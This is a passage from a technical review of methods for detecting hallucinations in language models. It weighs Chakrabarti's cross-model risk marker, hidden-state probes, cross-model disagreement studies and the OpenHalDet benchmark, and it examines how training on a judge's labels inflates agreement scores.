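| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.21 | 0.387 |

The KL divergence is 0.21 nats and its square is about 0.04, which leaves a variance of 0.34. If the reference model gave exactly the same probabilities as the generating model, every gap would be zero, and so would the divergence and the variance. The generating model's entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases, because its own distribution has not changed. Therefore, no calculation that uses only p_M, including entropy, can reveal the risk.

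Chakrabarti emphasizes where entropy appears in the formula. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy of the two models minus the generating model's entropy (here 1.01 − 0.80), so entropy enters the bias term and not the risk term. But the bias can't be computed from p_M alone either, as the same example shows. The algebra also doesn't rule out a correlation between entropy and disagreement. Entropy could still be a good warning if it tended to rise in real text wherever the two models disagree, though how often it does is an empirical question.

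The variance is also an awkward measure of over-commitment. If the generating model puts all its probability on 2002 and the reference model gives that year 0.05, the KL divergence is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, but the variance is zero because the generating model gives only one token any probability. A completely confident error therefore shows up as bias. High risk with low entropy arises instead when the generating model leaves a little probability on a token that the reference model almost rules out. With p_M = (0.95, 0.05) and p_O = (0.9999, 0.0001), the entropy is only 0.20 nats and the divergence 0.26, but the variance is 1.86. If the model then writes the second token, the error is an unlucky draw that most repeated samples would not contain.

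Chakrabarti reports that risk's share of the mean squared gap grows from 31% in Qwen3-1.7B to 49% in Qwen3-14B, measured on 58 biographies against Qwen3-32B. Both terms shrink with size, but the squared bias shrinks faster. At least part of this is arithmetic, because the KL divergence between two close distributions is roughly half the variance, so its square becomes negligible relative to the variance as the models converge. Moving p_O in the example to (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) cuts the divergence to 0.007 and the variance to 0.014, and raises the risk's share from 89% to over 99%. Any series of models that approach their reference should show a trend like this, whether or not larger models have a distinct way of failing.

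A second result is harder to explain this way. The average gap fell from 1.17 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.28 in the largest, while the gap's excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve, rose from 8.9 to 33.0. Larger models were closer to the reference model on average, but the remaining gap was concentrated in a few tokens. A marker could use this concentration if those tokens belong to fabrications.

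### From gaps to a marker

The marker uses only the gap at the token the model wrote. Chakrabarti fits a three-state Markov-switching model to the sequence of these gaps. The method assumes that each token belongs to one of three unobserved states, each with its own average gap and spread, and that the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. The fitting procedure finds the values that best account for the observed sequence, and can then estimate how likely each token is to belong to each state. The fit uses no judge labels. In at least 99.9% of the sequences, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured three states over two.

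The over-commitment state has the highest average gap. Chakrabarti fitted the model to long answers from four Qwen3 models, with Qwen3-14B as the reference, and compared the states with the judge's labels.

| Generating model | Average gap in the state (nats) | Standard deviation | Share of unsupported tokens in the state | Share of supported tokens in the state | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
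| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.36 | 2.75 | 42% | 25% | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.73 | 2.35 | 46% | 27% | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.26 | 1.98 | 43% | 25% | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 1.56 | 44% | 26% | 0.714 |

An average gap of 2.36 nats means that the smallest model typically gave its token about eleven times as much probability as the reference model did. For the 8B model, the factor was only a little over two. The state's name is somewhat misleading, because the gap's standard deviation exceeds its average in every model. If the gaps in the state follow a bell curve, the generating model was less committed than the reference model to about 20% of the state's tokens in the smallest model and 30% in the largest. The chance of staying in the state from one token to the next is only 0.42 to 0.45, so an average visit lasts less than two tokens, although Chakrabarti describes the state as "sticky".

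The shares in the table do not by themselves produce the reported AUROC. If the marker simply answered yes for tokens in the state and no for the rest, its AUROC would be

½ + (0.44 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.59

for the 8B model, and within 0.01 of that for the others. The reported 0.68 to 0.71 must therefore come from a graded score, but Chakrabarti doesn't explain how that score is built. The fitted probability of being in the state is the obvious candidate. Even this could mean two things, since one version of that probability uses only the text so far and another also uses the tokens that follow. Only a score of the former kind could warn a user while the model is still writing.

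Chakrabarti also reports no AUROC for plain entropy, or for the generating model's own token probability, on the tokens where the marker scored 0.68 to 0.71. The marker's AUROC therefore doesn't show that the reference model improves on these simpler signals. Token entropy reached 0.712 on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, though they used a different model and scored entities instead of tokens. Chakrabarti does not claim to outperform other detectors, and compares the marker with them in terms of mechanism.

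The over-commitment state is easy to confuse with the "precarious" state, which comes from a separate fit to each token's KL divergence, entropy and square root of the risk. A token is "grounded" if all three are low, "diverged" if all are high, and "precarious" if only the risk is high. The paper's main text also uses these names for the gap-only fit, but the AUROC is for the over-commitment state, which has the highest average gap.

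Chakrabarti uses the precarious state to study the text between two neighbouring claims when the first is unsupported. In Qwen3-14B, a token in this stretch had a 40% chance of being precarious if the next claim was also unsupported, and 23% if it was supported. The abstract reports this difference as "+69%", based on 178 pairs of claims. The corresponding figures were +15% for Qwen3-8B, +12% for OLMo-3-7B, +5% for Qwen3-4B and −4% for Qwen3-1.7B, so the effect was large only in Qwen3-14B.

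### What the reference model contributes

Chakrabarti calls the marker "verifier-free" and "white-box". It is verifier-free only in the narrow sense that it needs no judge verdicts, because the larger reference model is also an external check. It is white-box in that it needs token probabilities, but half the input to each gap comes from another model's probabilities. Chakrabarti accepts this dependence and argues that it is unavoidable, because only an outside reference can expose the risk.

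The reference model can miss errors it shares with the generating model. If both give 2002 a high probability, the gap is near zero and the marker stays low. This makes Qwen3-14B a poor choice of reference. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained all five dense models from 0.6B to 14B on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, then adjusted their probabilities to minimise the KL divergence from one of two teachers, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The reference model and the models under test therefore learned from the same teachers. In the biography experiment, the reference was Qwen3-32B, one of those teachers.

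Models from the same developer are more likely to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, in a second set of 349 models, also between those with the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

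A reference model from another developer would therefore help less than hoped. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to classify claims as true or false from the hidden states of 15 models, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Gorbett and colleagues found that the accuracy of the pair mattered as well as its diversity, since two models can make the same mistake fairly often simply because each makes many.

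More direct evidence for the general idea comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. Their marker has a second model read the first model's answer and computes

exp(−average of log p_O over the answer's tokens)

This measure, the reference model's part of Chakrabarti's gap, averaged an AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The generating model's own entropy averaged 0.59. Some of the best results came from pairs of similar size but different families, such as 0.90 when Qwen2.5-7B was the reference model for OLMo-3-7B's answers.

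The advantage disappeared on trivia questions that the models answered from memory, a task closer to fabrication. Entropy averaged 0.78 there, and the second model's marker averaged 0.75. When the models could consult a supporting passage, one pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, worse than guessing, though entropy still reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to errors that the two models share.

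Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found a similar benefit using only text. They sampled answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and measured how much more closely a model's answers resembled each other than they resembled the other models' answers. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, which is where repeated sampling misses confident errors, this difference was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. They also note that the measure becomes uninformative if the models are nearly identical.

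A second model can expose some confident errors, but one result in Chakrabarti's table doesn't fit the idea that it does so because it knows more. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, the judge accepted 69% of the claims by the reference model, 65% of those by Qwen3-8B and 37% of those by Qwen3-0.6B. The reference model's knowledge should therefore have helped far more with the 0.6B model's errors than with the 8B model's, yet the AUROC was slightly lower for the 0.6B model. Gorbett and Jana saw the opposite on trivia questions with a supporting passage, where the marker did better when the second model was much more accurate. Something other than knowledge, such as a claim's position in the response, may contribute to the agreement in Chakrabarti's data.

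### Using the marker to vouch for the judge

Almost every result about fabrication in the paper depends on the judge's labels, which determine where a fabrication begins, how often one follows another, and whether an intervention reduced fabrications. Chakrabarti acknowledges that systematic errors by the judge would carry through to these results. The usual remedy is to have people check a sample of the labels. Chakrabarti lists this as an open task, along with adding a second judge and testing the judge's sampling temperature.

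The paper instead offers the AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. Chakrabarti argues that because the marker does not use the judge's verdicts, agreement between the two is "independent corroboration" of the labels. Chakrabarti also reports that the main effects recur across model families and metrics.

The paper thus uses the same AUROC to support two claims, each of which assumes the other. In the analysis of over-commitment, the AUROC shows how well the marker detects unsupported tokens, provided the judge's labels are correct. In the discussion of limitations, it supports those labels, provided the marker is informative.

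The corroboration is also narrower than the results it is meant to support. The AUROC covers four Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B. Chakrabarti reports none for the larger Qwen3 models or for the OLMo and Llama models, even though the judge labelled claims from all of them. The AUROC also covers only labels that the judge reached by web search, whereas on one benchmark the judge worked from a fixed set of pages. Because it pools all tokens, it does not corroborate the results at specific weak points, such as claims near the start of a response, where Chakrabarti says the results are most sensitive to the judge.

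### After the first fabrication

A marker that stays high after an error would be useful, because errors tend to come in runs. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) described models that gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims. Chakrabarti finds a related pattern in long answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio for Qwen3-0.6B was 1.08.

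Chakrabarti concludes that larger models "snowball" faster, but this depends on expressing the effect as a ratio. The difference between the two rates was 20 or 21 percentage points in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. The ratio rose because the larger models made fewer errors after a supported claim. The same applies to the paper's headline finding that reliability "scales inversely". On LongFact++, Chakrabarti estimates that the share of unsupported claims grows by 14% over a response in Qwen3-0.6B and by 153% in Qwen3-32B. In absolute terms, the smallest model goes from 63% to about 72%, and the largest from 11% to about 28%. The largest model is far more reliable at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start. Its rise of 17 points is smaller than those of the 1.7B and 4B models (19 and 23).

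Runs of errors do not prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Restricting the analysis to mixed responses does not rule this out, since it removes only topics on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. Chakrabarti proposes that sampling turns risk into a fixed error. The model draws a token that the reference model would reject, and everything after it has to be consistent with it. But the runs also appear under greedy decoding, so errors can cluster without random draws. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio under greedy decoding was 1.43 for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.14 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.07 and 1.57 under ordinary sampling. Conditioning on an earlier error may still lead to more errors.

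To see how long the warning lasts, Chakrabarti aligned the responses at the first token of the first unsupported claim. The table compares each measure's peak and the level at which it later settles with its average over the five tokens before the fabrication. Risk here is the square root of the variance. The half-life is the number of tokens before half of the temporary rise disappears.

| Model | Half-life: risk | Half-life: entropy | Peak: risk | Peak: entropy | Settled: risk | Settled: entropy |
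|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.4 | 0.6 | +78% | +165% | 0% | +45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.1 | 0.9 | +124% | +215% | +6% | +38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.6 | 0.7 | +133% | +198% | +5% | +26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 0.2 | +101% | +144% | +9% | +11% |

Entropy clearly drops faster than risk, which supports the claim that it is a brief warning and that a detector sampling it a few tokens late will miss the peak. The claim that risk "persists" needs qualifying. Risk has a half-life of about four tokens, so most of its rise is gone within ten, and it then settles within 10% of its earlier level. Entropy settles 11% to 45% above its own earlier level, so over a longer stretch of text it stays further from its baseline than risk does. Chakrabarti also gives no matching curves for supported claims. Text can continue in many ways at the start of any claim, so some of the peak may have nothing to do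 with fabrication.

Chakrabarti repeated this analysis with other reference models. With Qwen3-32B in place of Qwen3-14B, risk again lasted longer than entropy, though the two runs used different sets of responses. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from another developer, is a more demanding test. It splits text into different tokens, so Chakrabarti had to map its probabilities onto Qwen3's vocabulary, which adds noise. Entropy still dropped faster on average, but the half-life of risk shrank to between 0.9 and 2.2 tokens. Much of the persistence therefore seems to depend on the reference model, or was lost in the mapping. These checks cover only the behaviour after a fabrication begins. Nobody has repeated the AUROC measurement of 0.68 to 0.71 with a different reference model, so that result has been shown only within one model family.

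Chakrabarti also tested whether risk causes later fabrications. When the generating model gave unusually little probability to the reference model's top choice, the software briefly reweighted the candidate tokens to shrink the variance of the gap without changing its mean. In the three-token example, halving the variance changes (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.49, 0.07, 0.44), so the method does not simply copy the reference model's preferences. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by between 35% and 74% in six models from three families, for instance from 35% to 13% in Qwen3-8B. Raising the variance did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the benefit did not come merely from disturbing the text. But Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and had only about 20 responses for each Qwen3 and OLMo model. The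 method also used the reference model to choose where to intervene and which tokens to suppress, so Chakrabarti treats the result as a ceiling on what such a method could achieve. A second version reduced risk only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21% to 60% of the later ones. The comparison group's fabrication rate was 100% by construction, so any change that led the model to write a different claim could have appeared to help.

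### Whether the model's own signals go quiet

Chakrabarti argues that the model's own signals weaken where fabrications are most common. The evidence comes from semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among repeated samples. In the four Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim had semantic entropy 28% to 34% lower than those that began a run. The claims that followed another were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). If semantic entropy is worse at detecting them, its overall AUROC would hide a serious weakness.

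The lower scores don't establish this, because Chakrabarti compares unsupported claims only with each other, and detection depends on how they compare with supported claims. If semantic entropy is also about 30% lower for supported claims at the same stage of a response, the detector ranks unsupported claims above supported ones as reliably as before.

Chakrabarti's adaptation of the method to single claims could also produce low scores because the other responses don't address the claim. An entailment model sorts 25 fresh responses to the original prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and the entropy is computed over these three groups. Suppose a follow-on claim is an invented detail that only one of the 25 responses mentions. The usual form of semantic entropy compares answers to a question about the detail, so it might find 25 different answers and give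 a high score. In Chakrabarti's version, the other 24 responses all fall into the neutral group and the entropy is only 0.17 nats, the same as the average for follow-on fabrications in Qwen3-8B.

The fresh responses also start from the prompt, not from the text containing the first fabrication, so they can't show whether the model has become more certain after its own error, as Chakrabarti's account predicts. Testing that would require sampling many continuations from just after the error. Chakrabarti leaves open a token-by-token comparison of detectors on this stretch of text.

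Older evidence suggests that models can detect many of their follow-on errors when asked in the right way. Zhang and colleagues took false claims that models had made in support of a wrong answer and presented them to the same models separately. GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its claims as incorrect, GPT-4 identified 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. The models had the information needed to reject these claims but still wrote them. Chakrabarti's algebra is compatible with this, because it limits only what can be calculated from the next-token probabilities at one position, not what the hidden states contain.

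## The view that hidden states register the error

Many researchers hold that a model's hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct, and that some of this information never reaches the output. If they are right, a probe trained on those states could catch wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability.

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. The middle layers may compute information about how well the model knows a fact, but training doesn't preserve this information in the last layers unless it helps with the prediction. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a separate detector on each layer of three models, using short questions about named entities. Detector performance peaked at about layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (an AUROC of 0.877), layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B,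 then declined in later layers.

The model loses very little information when it converts its final hidden state into probabilities, so the explanation that the decline comes from this conversion needs qualifying. Qwen2.5-7B multiplies a final hidden state of 3,584 numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of more than 100,000 tokens. Because there are far more scores than numbers in the hidden state, someone with the matrix and the full list of probabilities could in general solve for the final hidden state, up to its overall scale. Information can be lost earlier, between the middle layers and the final one, or later, when a researcher reduces the whole distribution to a single number such as entropy. The layer-by-layer test is evidence only about the earlier loss.

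Asking the model directly also detects hallucinations less well than a probe does. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences from their own long answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models on labelled examples of this task raised it only slightly.

### Building a probe

A researcher first chooses which hidden states to use. Obeso and colleagues use the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and score every token. Others use only the hidden state of an answer's last token, or average the hidden states of all its tokens. The researcher then runs the model on thousands of prompts, saves the chosen hidden states, and labels each one 1 if the judge rejected the claim and 0 if the judge accepted it.

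Fitting the probe means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The usual penalty for one example is the cross-entropy

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label and p is the probe's output. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.90, which the logistic function turns into p = 0.71. The penalty is 0.34 if the judge rejected the claim and 1.24 if it accepted it. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

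A linear probe can separate the two classes only with a flat boundary. Nonlinear probes pass the hidden state through a small neural network first. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector is a small transformer that reads a whole sequence of hidden states.

The last step is to test the probe on questions not used in training. The test questions should not be used to choose the layer either, because the best of 30 layers will score well partly by luck. Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each combination of method, model and dataset, so their main figures are probably somewhat high. When they fixed layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on one dataset and tested on another, most AUROCs were still between 0.75 and 0.93 if the detector had access to the answer.

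What a probe can detect also depends on which tokens it reads. On four sets of questions, with GPT-4o labelling the answers against reference answers, the same researchers' detector scored 0.82 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B from the question alone. Semantic entropy scored 0.74 to 0.81. The model had not written anything yet, so the detector was recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong rather than registering an error. Reading the answer as well raised the detector's score by 0.04 to 0.07.

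### Hidden states without labels

Some methods try to find a direction for truth in the hidden states without being told which claims are true. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and collects a hidden state for each version. A probe assigns them probabilities p₁ and p₀ of being true, and training minimises

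(p₀ − (1 − p₁))² + min(p₀, p₁)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas with 0.5 for both it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the penalty, so CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Someone has to determine that from a few labels. The probe can also minimize the penalty by tracking, instead of truth, any other property that always differs between the two versions.

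EigenScore needs no training. It samples several answers to a question, averages the hidden states within each answer to get one vector per answer, and computes the covariance matrix of these vectors. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions. Answers with similar meanings should have similar vectors and a low score. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore measures disagreement between samples, but it does so in the hidden states instead of the text. Both methods miss false answers that the model repeats in every sample.

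Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, examined an earlier method that uses a fixed formula to score an answer by the size and angle of the changes in its hidden states from layer to layer. In some models and datasets, right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely on these two quantities, and the pattern differed between models. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same two quantities did consistently better than the formula.

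Their own detector, SIVR, also relies on labels. For each token it measures how widely the hidden states spread across layers, both in volume and in direction, and adds the token's entropy. A small transformer then reads these three numbers in sequence. The directional measure is

c = 1 − ‖average of the layers' unit vectors‖

which is 0 if the hidden states of every layer point the same way and close to 1 if their directions cancel out. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR scored 0.895, an ordinary nonlinear probe called SAPLMA scored 0.837, and entropy scored 0.786. But on the multiple-choice test MMLU, none of the 15 methods that Srey and colleagues compared exceeded 0.53 with Llama-3.2-3B. Whatever these methods measure was no guide to correctness there.

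### Invented entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues ran the most detailed test on long answers. They took the 2,280 prompts in LongFact, an existing set of requests for factual detail, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Claude then searched the web and labelled the entities in each answer.

A judge's label covers a whole phrase even if only one token is wrong, so the researchers combined two penalties. The first compares the probe's output with the label at every token. The second uses only the highest output within each labelled phrase, so one high output is enough to mark a phrase as invented, while every output in a supported phrase must be low. Training starts with the first penalty and gradually shifts to the second.

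The researchers built a second kind of probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table gives the AUROC of both kinds on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers kept HealthBench and MATH out of the training data.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
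| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe's advantage is largest on long answers. On LongFact, at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the probe catches 65% of rejected entities and token entropy catches 30%. The advantage is less reliable elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the probe on TriviaQA (0.938 against 0.918), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. The TriviaQA figures are high for every method because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

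The linear probe is better evidence than the adapters that hidden states register errors, because it leaves the model unchanged. Adapters alter the computation, so they may teach the model to detect errors that it did not register before. Without a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, they also cut the 8B model's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding the penalty prevented this drop, with almost no loss in detection performance.

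Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person who independently checked 50 entities by searching the web agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every phrase it selected that contained an inserted error, and missed the rest only because it never selected them for checking. Probes are not scored on errors that Claude didn't select, so the only wrong labels that could affect the scores in this test were true claims marked as invented.

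A probe trained on one model's hidden states also works when that model processes text written by another. Across five models, the AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on the model's own. Obeso and colleagues take this to mean that the probes detect general features of factuality. It also makes the results weaker evidence that a model registers its own errors, because the reading model did not write the text. The probe may work because the reading model has learned the relevant facts, or because the wording and type of claim indicate an error. All the probes did better on answers from smaller models, which fits the first explanation, since a smaller model may not have learned facts that a larger model states correctly.

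### A detector that learns from the model's own verdicts

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on labels from the same model that wrote the answers. The model grades each answer three times, using the reference answer and any supporting passage, and the majority verdict becomes the label. After training, the detector needs no judge. It combines the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, their average entropy, and a summary of the hidden states at up to 50 tokens, and it learns how much weight to give each of the three for each answer. It can score 100 answers in about an eighth of a second once the model has generated them.

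When the model had a supporting passage, HaluNet scored higher than entropy for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD (0.839 against 0.732) and TriviaQA (0.893 against 0.723). The gaps were smaller for Qwen3-14B on SQuAD (0.781 against 0.705) and TriviaQA (0.856 against 0.719).

These comparisons don't show whether the gain came from the hidden states or the training labels, because the entropy measure was not trained on labels. Tong and colleagues addressed this by training versions of HaluNet on each signal separately, with the same labels. The versions that used hidden states consistently did better than those that used only log-probabilities or entropy. This is good evidence that hidden states register the error, but it is limited because the versions without hidden states received only averages over the whole answer, while the hidden states were processed in sequence.

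### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, removes many of the differences between papers by having 16 detectors score the same answers from the same models. The answers cover 17 datasets, which include factual questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Li and colleagues then dropped the abstentions.

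Averaged over all datasets, access to more of the model made little difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mean AUROC was 0.66 whether detectors used only text, probabilities or hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the means were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.65, respectively. The difference was clearer among the best detectors in each group. On the four main models, the best detector that used hidden states scored 0.75 to 0.78, and the best that used probabilities scored 0.68 to 0.73. Li and colleagues conclude that more access raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee a gain.

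Sorting the hidden-state detectors by their use of judge labels, as in this table of average AUROCs, helps explain the large differences among them.

| Detector | What it reads | Use of judge labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and their probabilities | None | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
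| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | None | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of sampled answers | None | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| CCS | Contrasting pairs of hidden states | Direction only | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | Choice of settings | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ICR Probe | Changes between layers, and attention | Full training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
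| PRISM | Hidden states after a guiding prompt | Full training | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MIND | Hidden states | Full training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Full training | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope never beat perplexity, which averages the log-probabilities of a single answer. Three of the four fully trained probes in the table beat perplexity on nearly every model. The benchmark's overview lists MIND as unsupervised, but according to the implementation notes, the researchers trained both MIND and the semantic entropy probe on the judge's labels. The semantic entropy probe's results (0.62 to 0.78) therefore don't show how well its label-free version works.

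This comparison still favours the trained probes. They learned from 60% of the labelled answers in each dataset, then predicted the same judge's labels on other answers from that dataset. None of the probability-based detectors had this advantage, so the benchmark, unlike the HaluNet experiment, cannot separate the value of hidden states from the value of labels.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the weaker detectors' results. Li and colleagues used the test labels to set the direction of each score, so a detector that ranks answers the wrong way round appears to work, and no AUROC in their results is below 0.50. HaloScope's figures for the two Llama models are also identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets. Two different models are very unlikely to match this often, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

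The best support for the hidden-state view comes from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where models may be confidently wrong. SAPLMA beat perplexity there by 0.06 to 0.22 on the four models. For Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.75 to perplexity's 0.56, and their 95% intervals did not overlap even though the test had only 154 answers. On ordinary trivia, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other for both Llama models. SAPLMA therefore helped most where the theory predicts that probabilities will fail, although for the Qwen models it was also about 0.09 better on trivia.

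### What training on a judge's labels costs

The detectors with the highest agreement learned from a judge, and this changes what their agreement means. The cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the probe outputs the probability that the judge rejects a claim, which is not the same as the probability that the claim is false. For claims with hidden state h, the two are related by

P(rejected | h) = s(h) · P(false | h) + f(h) · [1 − P(false | h)]

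Here s(h) is the share of false claims that the judge rejects, and f(h) is the share of true claims that it rejects. If both shares are the same for all claims, and s is larger than f, then ranking claims by their chance of rejection also ranks them by their chance of being false. In that case, the judge's mistakes add noise to training but do not change the ranking that the probe is trained to learn.

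A probe trained on a judge's labels can rank claims wrongly when the judge errs more on some kinds of claim than on others. Suppose a claim about an obscure botanist has a 20% chance of being false, but the judge finds so little online that it rejects half of the true claims of this kind. A claim about a president has a 40% chance of being false, but the judge rejects only 5% of such claims when they are true. If the judge catches 90% of the false claims in both cases, an ideal probe outputs 0.58 for the botanist and 0.39 for the president. It ranks the safer claim as riskier, and this ranking scores better against the judge's labels than the correct one would. The labels of Obeso and colleagues could contain this pattern, because they count a claim as hallucinated when the judge finds too little information.

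Their own audit suggests how much this could matter. Imagine 1,000 entities of which 300 are false, and a judge that rejects all 300 along with 16% of the 700 true ones, or about 111. A marker that knew the truth perfectly would rank the 300 above everything else but could not tell the 111 from the other true entities. Its AUROC against the judge would be

300/411 + ½ × 111/411 = 0.865

The probe with adapters scored 0.905 on LongFact. If these assumptions held, it would agree with the judge more closely than a perfect marker would, which is possible only if it predicts some of the judge's mistakes. The real figures may differ, since the 16% comes from rewritten Wikipedia passages and the share of false entities is invented. If more than about 40% of entities were false, a perfect marker would score above 0.905 and the argument would no longer apply.

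High agreement between a judge and a probe trained on its labels is therefore partly a product of the training, and is not independent evidence that the judge is right. A probe that scores 0.90 can be less useful for checking the judge than a marker that scores 0.70 without being trained on labels. Chakrabarti's marker has this advantage over the more accurate probes, though it may share other sources of error with the judge.

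Defenders of trained probes can reply that a probe may have learned more than the judge's habits, and that labels from another source can show this. Obeso and colleagues rescored their probes on 224 answers labelled by Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model. The probes had not just learned Sonnet's quirks, but both judges come from the same developer and rely on web search, so they may well make the same mistakes.

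Changing the type of evidence is a harder test. On TriviaQA, where the labels come from known answers, probes trained only on web-search labels for long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Gaps in web search cannot explain that result. The MATH result supports the same conclusion, but a probe's score there is its highest value anywhere in the solution, which tends to rise with length, and harder problems may produce both longer solutions and more errors.

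Tong and colleagues also had three people grade 300 answers. On the 284 that remained after they removed 16 ambiguous ones, HaluNet scored 0.874 against the majority verdict, compared with 0.737 for entropy and 0.757 for semantic entropy. HaluNet clearly predicts errors that people recognise. But the people agreed with the original judge on 94% of the answers, so only about 17 answers can help show whether HaluNet learned to detect errors or learned to predict the judge's verdicts. The people also saw the same reference answers as the judge, and a mistake in a reference could mislead both.

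If a probe trained on a judge's labels predicts human labels well, the judge's labels must be related to actual errors, but this does not show how accurate they are. As the formula shows, a judge that makes many mistakes can still train a good probe, provided the mistakes are spread evenly across different kinds of claim.

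## The view that agreement comes from shared shortcuts

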